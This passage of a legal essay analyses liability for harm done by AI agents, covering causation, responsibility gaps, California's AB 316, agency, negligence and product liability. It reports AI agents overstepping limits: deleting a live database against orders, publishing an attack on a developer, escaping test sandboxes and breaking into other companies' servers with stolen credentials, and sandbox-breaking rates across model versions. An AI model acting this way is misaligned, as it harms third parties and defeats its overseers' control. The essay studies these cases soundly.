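A high score also does not prove that the deployer should have known of the risk. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use probabilities from before the action, but not always the person's own estimates. A doctor who did not read the warnings about a drug should be judged by the probabilities in those warnings. Similarly, the deployer would be judged by what reasonable testing would have revealed. Here, a hundred trial runs would probably have shown about a dozen copied articles.

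Scoring is harder when several causes act at once. Suppose the deployer's instruction and the writer's request for "the full story" would each produce 12 copies in 100 runs on their own, and still produce 12 together. Removing either one changes nothing, so both score zero, although removing both would cut the number to 2. The paper's example of fishermen who together exhaust the stock raises the same problem, because each can truthfully say that fishing less would not have saved it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest first scoring the group as if it were one person, but they leave open how to divide that score among its members. An investigator should therefore remove the suspected causes together as well as separately.

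Their separate definition of intention helps distinguish the two configuration files. Roughly, a person intends an outcome if they would have acted differently had their action been unable to affect it. The deployer in variant 3 would have had little reason to write its instruction if the instruction had no effect on how much text the agent reproduced, so the deployer intended long reproductions. Going by the statement given, Rathbun's operator would have wanted an opinionated coding agent even if it could never attack anyone.

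### Finding the step where a task went wrong

Investigators may also want to know which step in a long log caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, tested whether language models could identify that step. They collected failure logs from 127 systems in which several AI agents shared a task. Three experts labelled the agent responsible and the "decisive error" in each log, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

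The labelling took the experts about 84 hours, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. The researchers gave models the logs all at once, one step at a time, or in halves, with the model repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. At best, models named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time. On one mature, hand-built system with longer logs, the best score for the step was 8.77%. These results are from models available by early 2025, including OpenAI's o1, and are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

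Better accuracy would not by itself settle who is liable. The labels identify an AI agent within the system, never the person who configured it. Calling something a mistake also assumes a standard of correct behaviour. In variant 3, the model that copies the article is following its deployer's instruction, so a tool that looks for the model's errors might find none. Choosing the earliest error is a convention that helps engineers decide what to repair first. In the Replit case, an engineer might pick the first unauthorized change, while a court would care more that the agent had access to live data at all.

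### The objection that contributions cannot be separated

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, doubt that this kind of separation is generally possible. They argue that human and machine contributions become entangled because an agent's behaviour is partly random, develops through its exchanges with the user, and adapts to new contexts. They call this entanglement "unmappability" and define it as the practical impossibility of reliably attributing particular elements of an output to the human or the machine. In their main example, an agent writes a research report. The user sets the purpose, the agent decides which sources to trust and how to arrange the findings, and the user may then revise the result.

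If reasonable record-keeping doesn't show which contributions came from the human and which from the AI, they would have the law treat the two as equivalent. In tort law, they would replace the search for causes with strict or no-fault liability for businesses, with rules that vary by sector.

Randomness is the least troublesome part of the objection, because repeated runs can measure it. Long interactions are harder to deal with. Lemkin worked with Replit's agent for over 100 hours, and nobody could repeat those conversations exactly. An investigator could restart the agent from a copy of its state saved just before the deletion, but that would test only the last few steps, not the days before them. Even the short newsletter task might be impossible to repeat faithfully if the developer had withdrawn the model or the web pages had changed.

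Still, we can attribute the main acts in the Replit incident without such an experiment, and without dividing each line of the app's code between the user (Lemkin) and the model. Lemkin forbade changes, the model deleted the data, and the deployer had connected the agent to the live database.

The matplotlib incident supports the objection better. The operator wrote parts of the soul document, the agent may have rewritten others, and the agent may have been influenced by its time on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did. But much of the uncertainty came from missing records. Soon after the attack, the Internet Governance Project's *Did an AI application really bully a human* (2026) asked whether a person had prompted the agent to submit its code and who had set up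 its blog. These questions are answerable, and the operator's statement later answered some of them. A dated history of the soul document would show who added "Don't stand down", and the private message logs would show whether the operator ordered the attack. Contributions are not inseparable just because the person who controlled the records did not keep or release them.

Mukherjee and Chang's argument is more persuasive for authorship, where a court may need to know which sentences a human wrote. Liability concerns a particular harmful act, and a court can hold more than one person responsible for it without deciding which part of the harm each caused. Their remedy of treating the model's contribution as equivalent to a human's also leaves open the hardest choice, which is whether the user, the deployer or the developer should answer for that contribution.

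## Whether the model's autonomy breaks the chain of responsibility

The user, the deployer and the developer could each reply that none of them should answer for the model's contribution, because the model's own choice separates them all from the harm. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The model chose the harmful step.
2. No person intended that step or could have foreseen it.
3. No person controlled the model when it took the step.
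4. A person is responsible for a harm only if they intended it, could have foreseen it or controlled what caused it.

If all four statements are true, no person is responsible. This argument is broader than the copyright argument about a missing direct infringer, because it would also defeat negligence claims and criminal charges.

### The responsibility gap and the superseding cause

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. As Krook (2026) summarizes his reasoning in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, manufacturers have traditionally answered for defects in their products, but a machine that learns can behave in ways its manufacturer cannot foresee. The manufacturer then lacks the control that justified holding it responsible. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

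Krook thinks AI agents fit this description. Neither an agent's developer nor the user who writes a request can predict what the agent will do with it. Krook also mentions what business ethicists call the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a bad outcome that no individual stands out as responsible.

In court, the argument would probably be a claim of superseding cause. The deployer of the newsletter agent might admit that letting the agent publish without approval was careless, but argue that the model's decision to copy was a separate event that relieved the deployer of responsibility. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators voting on a bill about this defence, links the defence to section 441 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, on independent forces that break the causal chain. It also notes that nobody had yet tested the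 "autonomy defense" in court.

An agent would not have acted without its developer, its deployer and the person who wrote the instruction, so its action is not independent in the way that lightning is. If a careless driver injures someone and lightning then strikes the hospital treating them, the lightning would have struck anyway. The agent's action is more like a fire that one person starts in combustible material another person left out. A defence based on the agent's autonomy therefore depends mainly on whether the defendant could have foreseen what the agent did.

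The model's choice also does not rule out people's choices as causes. In variant 3, the deployer told the agent to reproduce its sources at length and the model picked this article, so both contributed to the copying.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Courts do not generally require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events. The California Legislature's analysis gives the example of a company that makes navigation software for self-driving cars and, to save money, skips tests of how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping, and severely injures a pedestrian. The company could not have predicted that a car would speed up at that spot, but road closures are common, so an injury from mishandling one was foreseeable.

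Behaviour that surprises the first person to see it can become familiar. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), an earlier analysis of the same bill, describes an experiment by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, with a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing game. The system scored more points by circling in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire than by winning the race. Amodei had good reason to be surprised, but a developer releasing an agent in 2026 should know that models sometimes reach a goal in a way nobody wanted, even if the particular way is new.

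Yao takes seriously the argument that such failures are foreseeable as a class. Yao thinks this foreseeability helps establish that someone owed a duty of care but does not determine how to divide fault among several parties.

Whether a harm counts as foreseeable depends largely on how broadly a court describes it. If the description is "the agent does something undesirable", every harm is foreseeable, and negligence becomes close to strict liability. No harm would be foreseeable under a description as narrow as "the agent copies these ten paragraphs into Friday's issue". A sensible description is specific enough for someone to identify a precaution. For example, if the harm is "the agent publishes an article's wording when the user wants a summary", the user could compare the draft with its source before publication.

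### How often agents go beyond their authority

Developers' own measurements make it hard for them to claim that unauthorized actions were unforeseeable. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of the model, which it released in November 2026. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the model during testing. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

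The weakened sandbox made overstepping unusually easy, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. When Anthropic monitored its own use of Mythos 5.1, an intermediate version, it found overstepping in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single model responses). In those cases the model overstepped to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own.

Even a low rate of overstepping can make harm predictable over many tasks. Suppose an agent oversteps in 3.1% of situations of a certain kind, independently each time. The chance that it oversteps at least once in 100 of them is 1 − 0.969¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. At a rate of 0.01%, a service that produces a million responses would have about 100 incidents on average. A user who gives an agent one task can reasonably expect nothing to go wrong, but a company that runs the agent for all its users cannot. But a company that foresees some harm is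 not necessarily careless, because it may have taken every reasonable precaution.

The figure for Mythos 5.2 may also be too low. According to Pogorelec, suspicion of being tested appeared more often in the model's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. A developer that has given this warning can hardly cite a good test result as evidence that it had no reason to expect the model to overstep.

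### The decision to run the system

People make important decisions before any harm occurs, when they release a model, connect it to tools or switch off its safeguards. The argument from autonomy leaves these decisions out because it is based on control at the moment of the harm. Several cases in 2026 illustrate the role of these earlier decisions. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that one of its systems had escaped from a test environment. The system had then used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and obtain information it needed for a task.

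Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The same outside partner had built the security tests in all four. The models received instructions saying they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. They also ran without the security safeguards of the released versions, which is standard in such tests. People built the tests, made the configuration error and chose to run the models without safeguards, though nobody wanted the break-ins. A victim could sue over any of those acts without showing that anyone controlled what the model did next.

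Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, expects accountability to depend on what companies knew and what guardrails they had. In an interview with Tucker, he compared it to owning a tiger and not locking its cage. The owner did not intend the attack but knew it could happen, and so is responsible for leaving the cage unlocked. Nelson hesitated to call the models tigers without locks. His comparison describes negligence, but American law generally holds a tiger's owner strictly liable, regardless of the precautions taken.

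Developers also have some influence over what models do after release. The rate of overstepping fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, which suggests that a developer can make it much rarer, though the figures do not show how Anthropic did so. This weakens Matthias's claim that we must either ban unpredictable machines or accept a responsibility gap. The law can instead hold people who choose to run such machines responsible for the risk.

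His argument is more persuasive about blame than about compensation. A company that carelessly lets a model break into someone's servers deserves less blame than one that orders the break-in, but the victim's repair bill may be the same. Nobody has yet tested this in court with the Hugging Face case. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) reported in August that Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes but did not then plan to take legal action.

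### Intent as a legal tool

Neither negligence nor direct copyright infringement requires the defendant to have intended the harm. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that where intent does matter, the law uses it to allocate responsibility rather than to describe someone's mental state.

In the contract case *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious agreement. American electronic commerce statutes also recognize contracts that software makes without human review. Gervais and Nay explain that a person's decision to use the software for transactions supplies the intent a contract requires. In criminal law, courts infer intent from conduct and circumstances, and they can convict companies even though companies have no minds.

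Gervais and Nay ask when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They would attribute that conduct to an identifiable person or company, without making the system a legal person. Their evidence that the problem is real includes two experiments in which AI agents kept pursuing their goals through repeated failures and developed negotiation strategies that nobody had programmed.

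This account works well for contracts, because someone who sends an agent to make deals has chosen to make deals through it. It is less useful for acts outside the agent's purpose. A deployer's decision to offer an agent for writing news items supplies an intention to publish news, but not to publish somebody else's article. A court could still treat the copying as intentional, but it would need a further reason, such as evidence that the deployer knew about the problem and ignored it.

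### Whether a machine's choice can count as volition

Copyright law makes it harder to base a company's responsibility on its earlier decisions. Netcom chose to run its servers and Cablevision chose to build its recorder, but neither choice made the company the maker of its users' copies. *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (Chatterjee and Fromer, 2019) explains that copyright requires volition at a particular point, the making of the infringing copy. When an agent copies an article on its own initiative, the model may be the only thing that made a choice at that point. The paper considers whether such a choice could satisfy the requirement.

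They define volition as the mental state that causes a willed action, as opposed to an involuntary movement such as a seizure. They then draw on a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a mental state's conscious properties, which are what it feels like to be in that state, and its functional properties, which are the part it plays in producing behaviour. In an example from the philosopher David Chalmers, pain feels unpleasant, but it also has the function of making a person recoil and say "ow", typically in response to damage to the body.

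A machine might have the functional properties of a mental state without the conscious ones. In the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle concluded that running a program does not by itself produce understanding, but he accepted that the room could give the same answers as a native speaker. Someone who thinks machines can never be conscious can therefore still agree that they might have functional volition.

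Chatterjee and Fromer doubt that copyright requires consciousness. On the dominant American view, copyright exists to give people incentives to create and distribute works, and something can respond to incentives without experiencing them. The provider would pay the damages, so a court would not have to treat the machine as morally responsible. People can also be liable for copying without realizing it, as the singer Michael Bolton was for subconsciously copying an Isley Brothers song he had heard decades earlier.

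One thought experiment replaces each internet server with a person who copies every message and passes it on. Under the reasoning in *Cablevision*, each person would be acting volitionally, although the servers that did the same work were not. The example is a good challenge to a rule based only on whether a human or a machine made the copy. But it does not show that servers should be liable, since one could equally conclude that people who copy everything mechanically should not be.

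Chatterjee and Fromer suggest that, to have functional volition, a machine may need to be able to judge whether copyright is likely to protect the material and to refuse to copy it, which a photocopier cannot do. A more demanding test would require the machine to judge whether the copying was fair use, an ability they considered far off in 2019. Today's agents can read an article, recognize that a newspaper published it and decline to reproduce it. They can also at least try to judge whether copying it would be fair use.

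If a machine passes the test, its copying counts as its provider's, much as an employee's copying counts as the employer's. Autonomy then counts toward the provider's responsibility instead of against it, because the better a system is at deciding whether to copy, the stronger the case that its provider made the copy. The theory does not treat the machine as a legal person, so it is compatible with the Ninth Circuit's description of Perplexity's Assistant as a tool.

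The theory would give the newspaper a direct claim against a provider in variant 2, because the agent could have written the summary the writer asked for, and in variant 1, because the agent could have refused the writer's order to copy. The result in variant 1 is consistent with the copy shop's liability for course packs that a professor ordered. But the theory would expose providers to many more claims than the control test does, including claims over copying that their users deliberately ordered.

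Chatterjee and Fromer acknowledge that their approach might lead providers to build less discerning machines to avoid liability. Human review before copying is another possible response, but it would remove much of the benefit of automation. They also leave open what makes someone the "principal" for whom a machine acts. They mention the business that creates or deploys it, which does not help the newspaper choose between the developer and the deployer when these are different businesses. The writer, whose task the agent was carrying out, might also qualify.

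Courts may not need the theory if Denicola is right that copyright's volition requirement has little to do with mental states. A New York court that adopted the theory would have to reconcile it with *Cablevision*, perhaps by limiting that decision to machines that carry out their users' commands.

### Crimes that no human intended

The responsibility gap is most likely to exist in criminal law, because serious crimes usually require a guilty mind. Krook imagines an agent that organizes a crime by hiring people through online labour platforms. Each worker performs a small task without knowing the whole plan, so the workers may lack criminal intent, and the agent cannot legally have any. A site called RentAHuman already lets agents hire people for physical tasks, and one agent posted a listing for someone to bring a Pepsi to a man at a Barcelona club.

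Only one of Krook's three scenarios clearly leads to a crime that no human intended. In that scenario, a user gives the agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime to achieve it. In another, a user orders a crime that a team of agents carries out through hired workers. That user is guilty, but the order is hard to trace through the agents and workers. In the third, the user is anonymous, so nobody knows what they wanted. Investigators therefore can't tell whether anyone is guilty, which is a problem of evidence.

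Krook also discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a chatbot on the Replika app that he planned to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot replied, "That's very wise." English courts have held that a few encouraging words can make a person an accessory to a crime, so a human who had written the chatbot's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. Because a chatbot wrote them, nobody is liable as an accessory, but Chail was still responsible for his own acts.

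The break-ins by AI models come closer to being crimes for which no person is criminally responsible. Tucker reports that some legal experts expect prosecutors to face an extremely high burden, because the models acted autonomously and there is no evidence that anyone designed them to hack other networks.

Gervais and Nay point out, however, that the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, recognizes not only intention but also knowledge, recklessness and negligence as guilty states of mind. A developer might be reckless if it knew that its agent often broke into other systems but released it without safeguards, even if it hoped there would be no more break-ins. A developer that tested its agent carefully probably would not be reckless if the agent then did something new.

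Krook would make users and hired workers strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, punish people who knowingly get around an agent's guardrails, and make developers strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. He rejects criminal responsibility for agents as impractical. Punishing people who bypass guardrails is the easiest of his proposals to defend, because they act deliberately. Strict criminal liability for a worker who delivers a package without knowing its purpose would be much harsher, and less necessary if the victim can sue someone for compensation.

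### What California's AB 316 bars

California has rejected the autonomy argument as a defence to civil claims. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added a section to its Civil Code, which the law firm Baker Botts says took effect on 1 January 2026. If a plaintiff alleges that AI caused a harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, whether a user or a company, may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm".

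The statute still allows other defences, including evidence about causation and foreseeability. A defendant can also present evidence that "any other person or entity" was at fault. The table applies the statute to arguments a deployer might make.

| Deployer's argument | Effect of AB 316 |
|---|---|
| "The model made its own decision, so we are not responsible" | Barred |
| "The harm would have happened without our instruction" | Allowed |
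| "Reasonable testing would not have revealed this kind of risk" | Allowed |
| "The developer was more at fault than we were" | Allowed |
| "The model itself was partly at fault" | Probably barred, because a model is not a person or entity |

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the barred defence was theoretical, since nobody appeared to have used it in California. Supporters cited Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised customers discounts that did not exist. The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The Canadian tribunal that heard the case said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called this "a remarkable submission", and rejected it.

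TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and could amount to strict liability. The committee replied that the bill did not change the basis for liability. TechNet's concern about foreseeability was understandable, because the May 2025 version of the bill had no provision on what defendants could still argue. The final text resolves much of that concern by expressly allowing evidence about foreseeability.

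The California Legislature's final analysis says the bill seeks to prevent defendants from arguing that an AI system "acted unforeseeably", but the statute allows evidence on foreseeability. A court would give more weight to the statute's words than to the analysis. The most workable reading is that autonomy alone does not prove a harm was unforeseeable, but a defendant can show why a reasonable person in its position would not have expected the harm. On that reading, a superseding cause defence can still succeed with such evidence.

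AB 316 would not solve the newspaper's copyright problem, because federal law determines who infringes copyright and a state cannot change that law's requirements. A provider could still argue that neither it nor anyone else engaged in the volitional conduct needed for direct infringement.

### What autonomy changes

In civil cases, a model's autonomy does not by itself remove responsibility. If the law requires fault and everyone took reasonable care, a victim may have nobody to sue successfully, but that can also happen with an ordinary machine. Autonomy more often moves responsibility from the user to the provider. In variant 2, the writer asked for something lawful and had little reason to expect copying. The developer could have measured how often its model copied, and the deployer could have checked the item before publication.

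That shift does not happen in variant 1, where the agent did what the writer wanted, and it does not always happen when the model has more freedom. The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer chose to let it publish without approval, and a person who deliberately gives an agent that freedom takes on some of the risk.

Autonomy also makes responsibility harder to prove, even when there is good reason to hold someone liable. The claimant may need to know how often the model had behaved this way before, what the provider knew and which precautions would have worked. Most of that evidence belongs to the provider, and even the provider can have trouble finding it. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' test sessions and identified three break-ins, but missed a set of records containing a fourth. It later searched about 481 million records, of which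 software flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other incidents as serious. The newspaper in variant 2 could not search the developer's records itself, and would probably need a court order to obtain the test results showing how often the model copied articles when users asked for summaries.

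## Agency, negligence and product liability as other ways to assign responsibility

Under the volitional conduct doctrine, a court must identify the person who made a copy. Three other bodies of law can make someone liable for harm directly caused by another person or a machine. Under agency law, a delivery company pays when its driver carelessly hits a cyclist. Under negligence law, a hotel that gives a guest's key to a stranger can be liable for the theft that follows. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must compensate a person scalded by its faulty kettle, even if someone else switched it on. A court may therefore be able to hold a person responsible for a model action without first deciding whose act it was.

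### When a principal answers for a human agent

In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of another, called the principal. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the principal must agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent must agree to do so. A lawyer who negotiates for a client is an agent, and so is an employee who orders stock for a shop.

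A deal binds the principal if the agent had authority to make it. Authority is "actual" when the agent reasonably believes, from the principal's words or conduct, that the principal wants the deal. It is "apparent" when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe this. If a shop owner secretly forbids the manager to place orders above $10,000, a supplier who doesn't know about the limit can still enforce an ordinary $12,000 order. A principal can also approve an unauthorized deal afterwards, which lawyers call ratification.

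The most important rule for torts is that an employer is vicariously liable for those that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. Whether a worker is an employee depends mainly on whether the hirer has the right to control how the work is done. Someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber, is usually not liable for the contractor's carelessness.

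An employer can be liable even when the employee disobeyed. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), an English bus driver obstructed a rival's bus, although his company had given its drivers written orders not to. The company was still liable because he was doing the job it had hired him to do. It would not have been liable if he had taken the bus on an errand of his own. Employers hire people partly to make choices, and they are liable for bad choices made in the course of the job.

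### Why software is not a legal agent

An AI agent does not fit the *Restatement*'s definition of agency, which reserves the roles of principal and agent for persons. The commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if the program malfunctions in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* adds that a model cannot genuinely agree to act for anyone. A model also has no money, whereas a human agent remains personally liable for torts and can sometimes be made to reimburse the principal.

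Calling the program an instrument does not excuse its user, since people are responsible for what they do with their tools. But the idea fits a hammer better than an AI agent. *Limpus* drew a line between doing a job badly and running an errand of one's own. A hammer can do neither, so the law of tools has no equivalent of that line. Treating the agent as a tool also leaves open whose tool it is, as the dispute over Perplexity's shopping assistant showed.

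For these reasons, some scholars would apply agency rules by analogy, treating the person or company that delegates the task as the principal. According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues*, such a principal could be vicariously liable for what the AI agent does, or liable for the principal's own carelessness in selecting an unsuitable agent or failing to supervise it. If the AI agent passes parts of its task to other agents, a claim of poor supervision fits better than one of poor selection, because the principal did not select those agents.

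The best argument for the analogy is that a business should not escape liability by replacing an employee with software that does the same work. But vicarious liability normally depends on an employee's tort, which a model cannot commit, so a court would have to consider whether a human who did the same thing would have been liable. The court would also have to decide who the principal is. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* assumes that the principal has enough control for vicarious liability, but a user who types one sentence may not. That user is more like a plumber's customer, and the deployer, which sets the standing instructions and the tools, is more like the plumber's employer.

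IMDA reports that members of the Singapore working group briefly explored a similar idea, that a deployer could be responsible for an agent's actions because it had authorized them, but then gave priority to contract and tort.

### Contracts that software makes

American legislators have made the analogy largely unnecessary for contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is the model statute that Denicola cited to show that a business's software can bind the business. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without human review. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. Despite the name, an electronic agent does not need to be a legal person or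 to consent to anything.

Section 14 leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary contract law and does not determine whether a user is bound when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Sebastian Heyneman's agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept. If a state's version of UETA had governed the deal, he could not have escaped it merely because no human had reviewed it. He could still have argued that he had asked for a speaking slot or meetings, not a sponsorship. The organizers could have replied, by analogy with apparent authority, that he had sent the agent to arrange his attendance and that they had no way of knowing its limits.

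A party that makes a mistake in a contract can sometimes cancel it if the other side knew about the mistake at the time. In the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), as IMDA recounts it, a cryptocurrency exchange failed to update its security credentials and lost access to market prices. A trading firm's algorithm then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Because both sides had used software, the court considered what the trading firm's programmer knew when writing the program. The programmer had not known of any mistake, so the trades stood. The dissenting judge would have considered whether a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have recognized the price as an obvious error.

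The majority's approach suited a program that followed fixed rules. IMDA notes that an AI agent may make choices its programmer never contemplated, and that the people who control it might then use its unexpected behaviour to disclaim liability. The dissent's test avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on anyone having considered the trade in advance, but it would leave businesses less certain which deals a court would uphold.

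None of this helps the newspaper in the newsletter example, which made no contract with the writer about republishing its article.

### Air Canada's chatbot and Workday's screening software

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, awarded Jake Moffatt about C$650 in damages after Air Canada's chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. He needed to fly after his grandmother died in November 2022, and the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The chatbot also linked to a page of the airline's website that said the discount was not available after travel. Air Canada refused his claim.

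The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. It rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but it did not decide that the chatbot was the airline's legal agent. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot's answer was untrue, and the customer had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The airline did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

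*Moffatt* is persuasive authority on a deployer's responsibility for what its system tells customers. But it is a small-claims decision that does not bind other courts, and the case did not involve the chatbot's developer. It also depended on the customer's reliance on what the chatbot said, and a newspaper whose article an agent copies has not relied on anything the agent said.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, the alleged legal agent was Workday, the company that supplied the screening software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleged that he was rejected for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Federal employment discrimination laws cover employers' agents as well as employers. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, let Mobley proceed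 with his claim that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the traditional task of rejecting candidates. She distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet that an employer uses to sort applications.

On this reasoning, the more of a decision the software makes, the stronger the case against its provider. IMDA lists *Mobley* as raising the question of whether a firm that sells such a service acts as its customer's agent or just follows the customer's instructions. The *Mobley* ruling depends on the wording of the discrimination statutes, so a court need not extend it to other harms. It addressed whether the claims could proceed, not whether the software discriminated. Judge Lin's May 2025 ruling didn't decide that either, but provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

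### The care that each party owes

A negligence claim doesn't require a principal-agent relationship. A claimant can sue anyone whose own carelessness caused the harm, including several people at once. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) examines how American negligence and product liability law apply to AI agents, and concludes that the law needs specific refinements rather than a new system.

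A common way to decide what care requires is the formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person who omits a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent copies an article once in every 1,000 requests for a summary, and that each copy causes a $2,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $2,000 = $2 per request. Software that compares the draft with its source costs 5 cents per request and catches nine copies in ten, preventing $1.80 of expected loss, so omitting it would be careless. Paying an editor $15 to check each item would prevent at most $2 of expected loss, so omitting that check would not be careless under the formula.

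According to Herbosch, a developer's two main duties are to build reliable software and to give adequate instructions for its use. Reliability is hard to define because errors differ in importance. A medical tool that misses a tumour usually does more harm than one that flags a healthy scan, but a tool that flags too many healthy scans becomes useless. A developer is not necessarily negligent because its agent performs worse than a competitor's. For the hypothetical agent that hacked a cloud service to get Alice into a class, IMDA suggests that reasonable steps could have included training the model to follow instructions, building safeguards against illegal acts, and telling downstream businesses how those safeguards might fail.

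A warning that an agent sometimes copies text when asked for a summary lets a deployer add a check, but a general warning that agents may behave unexpectedly doesn't help anyone choose a precaution. The Singapore group worried that if every company could protect itself with such disclaimers, users would end up bearing the risk.

A deployer's duty depends more on its relationship with the person harmed. A doctor owes care to patients, and Air Canada owed care to its customer. American law also imposes a general duty to take reasonable care when one's conduct risks physical harm to others. Where a duty exists, Herbosch thinks the deployer must choose an agent suited to the task and supervise it sensibly. If close supervision is impossible, he thinks the court should focus on the decision to use the agent and to keep using it. He would expect more of deployers that know more about the system's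 limits. He would be more lenient with people who monitor long, repetitive tasks, because humans are bad at sustained attention and frequent false alarms make them ignore real ones.

Much of this also applies to users, because Herbosch counts a doctor who uses a scan-reading tool, or the driver of a semi-autonomous car, as a deployer. For a general-purpose agent sold to the public, the Singapore group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". Alice probably met this standard, because she told her agent to ask before any high-impact action. The operator of the agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer is in a weaker position, because they left it running for six days after the attack.

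### Duty, foreseeability and proof

The victim of an AI agent is often a stranger to the companies behind it. IMDA notes that in Singapore a claimant must show a sufficiently close relationship with the defendant, and that a company may lack one even if it was best placed to prevent the harm. Otherwise the company would owe a duty to the whole world. One possible answer is that a company offering its agent for use on a very large scale should expect it to affect strangers.

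A negligence claim can still succeed when the model chose the harmful step, as long as the general kind of harm was foreseeable. One view in the Singapore group was that a company deploying a trading agent could foresee financial losses from bad trades, and so might be liable if the agent caused losses by stealing from other users' accounts. That view defines the kind of harm too broadly. Bad trades lose the client's own money, while theft harms people who never accepted the agent's risks, and preventing each takes different precautions.

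Causation is harder to prove because even a well-trained agent makes mistakes. Showing that a developer trained its model carelessly does not prove that better training would have prevented this mistake. Herbosch compares this to medicine, where a patient may not know whether proper treatment would have worked. Some courts compensate such patients for the lost chance of a better outcome, and he would consider extending that approach to AI. Ordinarily, the claimant needs to show only that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. The claimant could meet that standard with the invented reruns of variant 3 if they were representative.

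One party's carelessness does not necessarily excuse another's. In a case about a semi-autonomous car, Tesla argued that the driver's negligence relieved the company of liability. Herbosch doubts that such arguments will often succeed, because American law can hold people liable for carelessness that enabled someone else's. He adds that developers should not have an incentive to design systems that make the deployer look negligent instead of systems that are safe.

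IMDA reports that most of the Singapore group thought the common law, mainly contract and negligence, could handle many cases involving AI agents, though it might need some adaptation. Members expected claimants to face serious practical difficulties, because they must prove what happened inside a complex system built by several companies. Some thought courts could handle this like other difficult evidence. Others thought AI was unique, because even someone with access to the training data might not be able to tell which fault had caused a particular act.

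The group left three matters for further study: how to divide responsibilities along the supply chain, how to help people with little bargaining power, and who should bear losses from truly unforeseeable acts. It suggested that requirements to keep records, or presumptions in the claimant's favour, might make claims easier to prove. The European Union has adopted both ideas in its product liability rules.

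### Defective products in American law

In product liability, the claimant has to show that the product was defective, not that a particular person behaved badly. Under American law, as Herbosch describes it, the defendant must have sold the product, and a defect already present when it left the defendant's hands must have caused the harm. Some courts have treated software as a service, particularly when it mainly provided information. Herbosch expects courts to treat AI agents as products, although the argument for doing so is weaker when a company runs the agent itself and charges for the results.

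A harmful output does not by itself prove a defect. American law recognizes three types of defect:

- A *manufacturing defect* exists when the product departs from its intended design. Liability is strict.
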